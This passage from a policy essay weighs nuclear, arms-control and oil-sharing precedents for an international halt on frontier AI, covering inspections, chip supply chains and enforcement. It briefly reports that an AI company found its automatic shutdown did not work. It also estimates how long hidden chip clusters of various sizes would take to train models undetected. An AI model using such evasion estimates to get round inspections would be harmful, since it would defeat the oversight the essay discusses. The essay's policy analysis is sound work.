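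In *Going Nuclear?*, Backovsky and Bryson answer the criticism that nuclear governance developed only in response to crises. They accept most of the history and agree that AI cannot wait the 11 years that passed between Hiroshima and the founding of the IAEA. But they argue that no system can guarantee flawless behaviour, and that learning from a mistake is not a poor outcome. That is true of mistakes that people survive, but whether a failed halt would be one of them is part of the wider dispute about AI risk. In the surveys that Roussel and colleagues cite, between 38 and 51 per cent of researchers saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, while many others thought it less likely.

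Governments could also learn from smaller failures. While the consequences were still limited, OpenAI discovered that its automatic shutdown did not work and repaired it. Two governments could learn more from a joint pause of a few days, with a fixed end date, than from a discussion exercise, because companies would actually have to stop and inspectors would have to confirm that they had. The 2025 proposal would likewise begin with transparency and confidence-building measures before moving to a full halt. None of this would reproduce the pressure of a real emergency, in which one side might believe it was about to win.

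### Would arms control be a better model?

Arms control may look like a better precedent than oil sharing if a halt requires rivals to stop valuable work and inspect each other. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* calls the nuclear and chemical weapons regimes the strongest precedents because they combine binding duties with inspections. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities and has over 1,400 surveillance cameras, while none of the three standby regimes has comparable monitoring.

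That is a good argument about how to maintain a halt. It is less relevant to starting one at short notice, because most arms-control treaties follow long negotiations and have no emergency trigger.

Nuclear history also suggests that a country may reject controls it considers unfair. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would control dangerous nuclear work. According to research that Hatz summarises, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and wanted to stop others acquiring the bomb. China could see a halt that froze the American lead in AI in the same way as the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan. Gan's model gives some support to this concern. In the model, if the leader can expect 55 per cent of the control in a race instead of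 half, the follower gains less from pausing, and the agreement lasts less than 11 months instead of 19.

Hatz replies to critics that a comparison can be useful even when two technologies differ. It can supply concepts such as deterrence, show which policies would probably fail, and make ambitious ideas easier to discuss. This is a persuasive defence of studying nuclear history, but it also lowers the standard, because a precedent that only suggests ideas cannot show that a halt would work.

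The 2025 proposal cites precedents for almost every article, but states that precedent shows a plan "can be effectuated, not that it will be effective". The precedents only partly support even the claim that the plan can be put into effect. Countries have accepted inspections in one treaty, limits on production in another and restrictions on research in national law, but not all of these together for a technology that their companies were racing to develop.

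Enforcement of a halt might go far beyond any standby regime. Under the proposal, members could, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb data centres to prevent the development of superintelligence. It cites the June 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites as a precedent. Those strikes show that states will use force for such a purpose, but they evidently did not resolve the issue, since new attacks began eight months later.

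### Where AI is easier to control

The oil-importing countries that founded the IEA did not control the supply they were worried about. The main suppliers of AI chips, however, are in countries that could join a halt or work closely with a country that did. The 2025 proposal estimates that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print them, and two or three companies make most of the specialised memory. China is developing its own supply chain, so this advantage may shrink.

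Frontier AI development also involves few people and companies. The proposal estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. An IEA collective action needs the agreement of 32 governments, whereas an AI halt could begin with two, since the United States and China contain most of the leading developers. The halt would eventually have to cover everyone else.

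AI is more tangible than critics suggest. Backovsky and Bryson point out that all computing needs space, energy and equipment. According to the proposal, data centres with more than 100,000 chips of the H100 type, a common AI processor, are hard to hide because of their size and electricity use. Intelligence agencies could probably find sites with 10,000. The proposal describes detection as uncertain at 1,000 chips and likely to be quite difficult below 100.

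Those sizes matter because they determine how long a secret run would take. By the proposal's calculation, 16 H100 chips would need two years to reach its limit of 10²⁴ operations. At the same efficiency, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips would reach the limit in about 12 days but need more than three years for 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 10,000 could complete the larger run in about four months. Inspectors would therefore have a good chance of catching a very large secret run, but a much worse chance of enforcing the proposal's low limit. As algorithms improve, smaller clusters that are easier to hide would be enough to train dangerous models.
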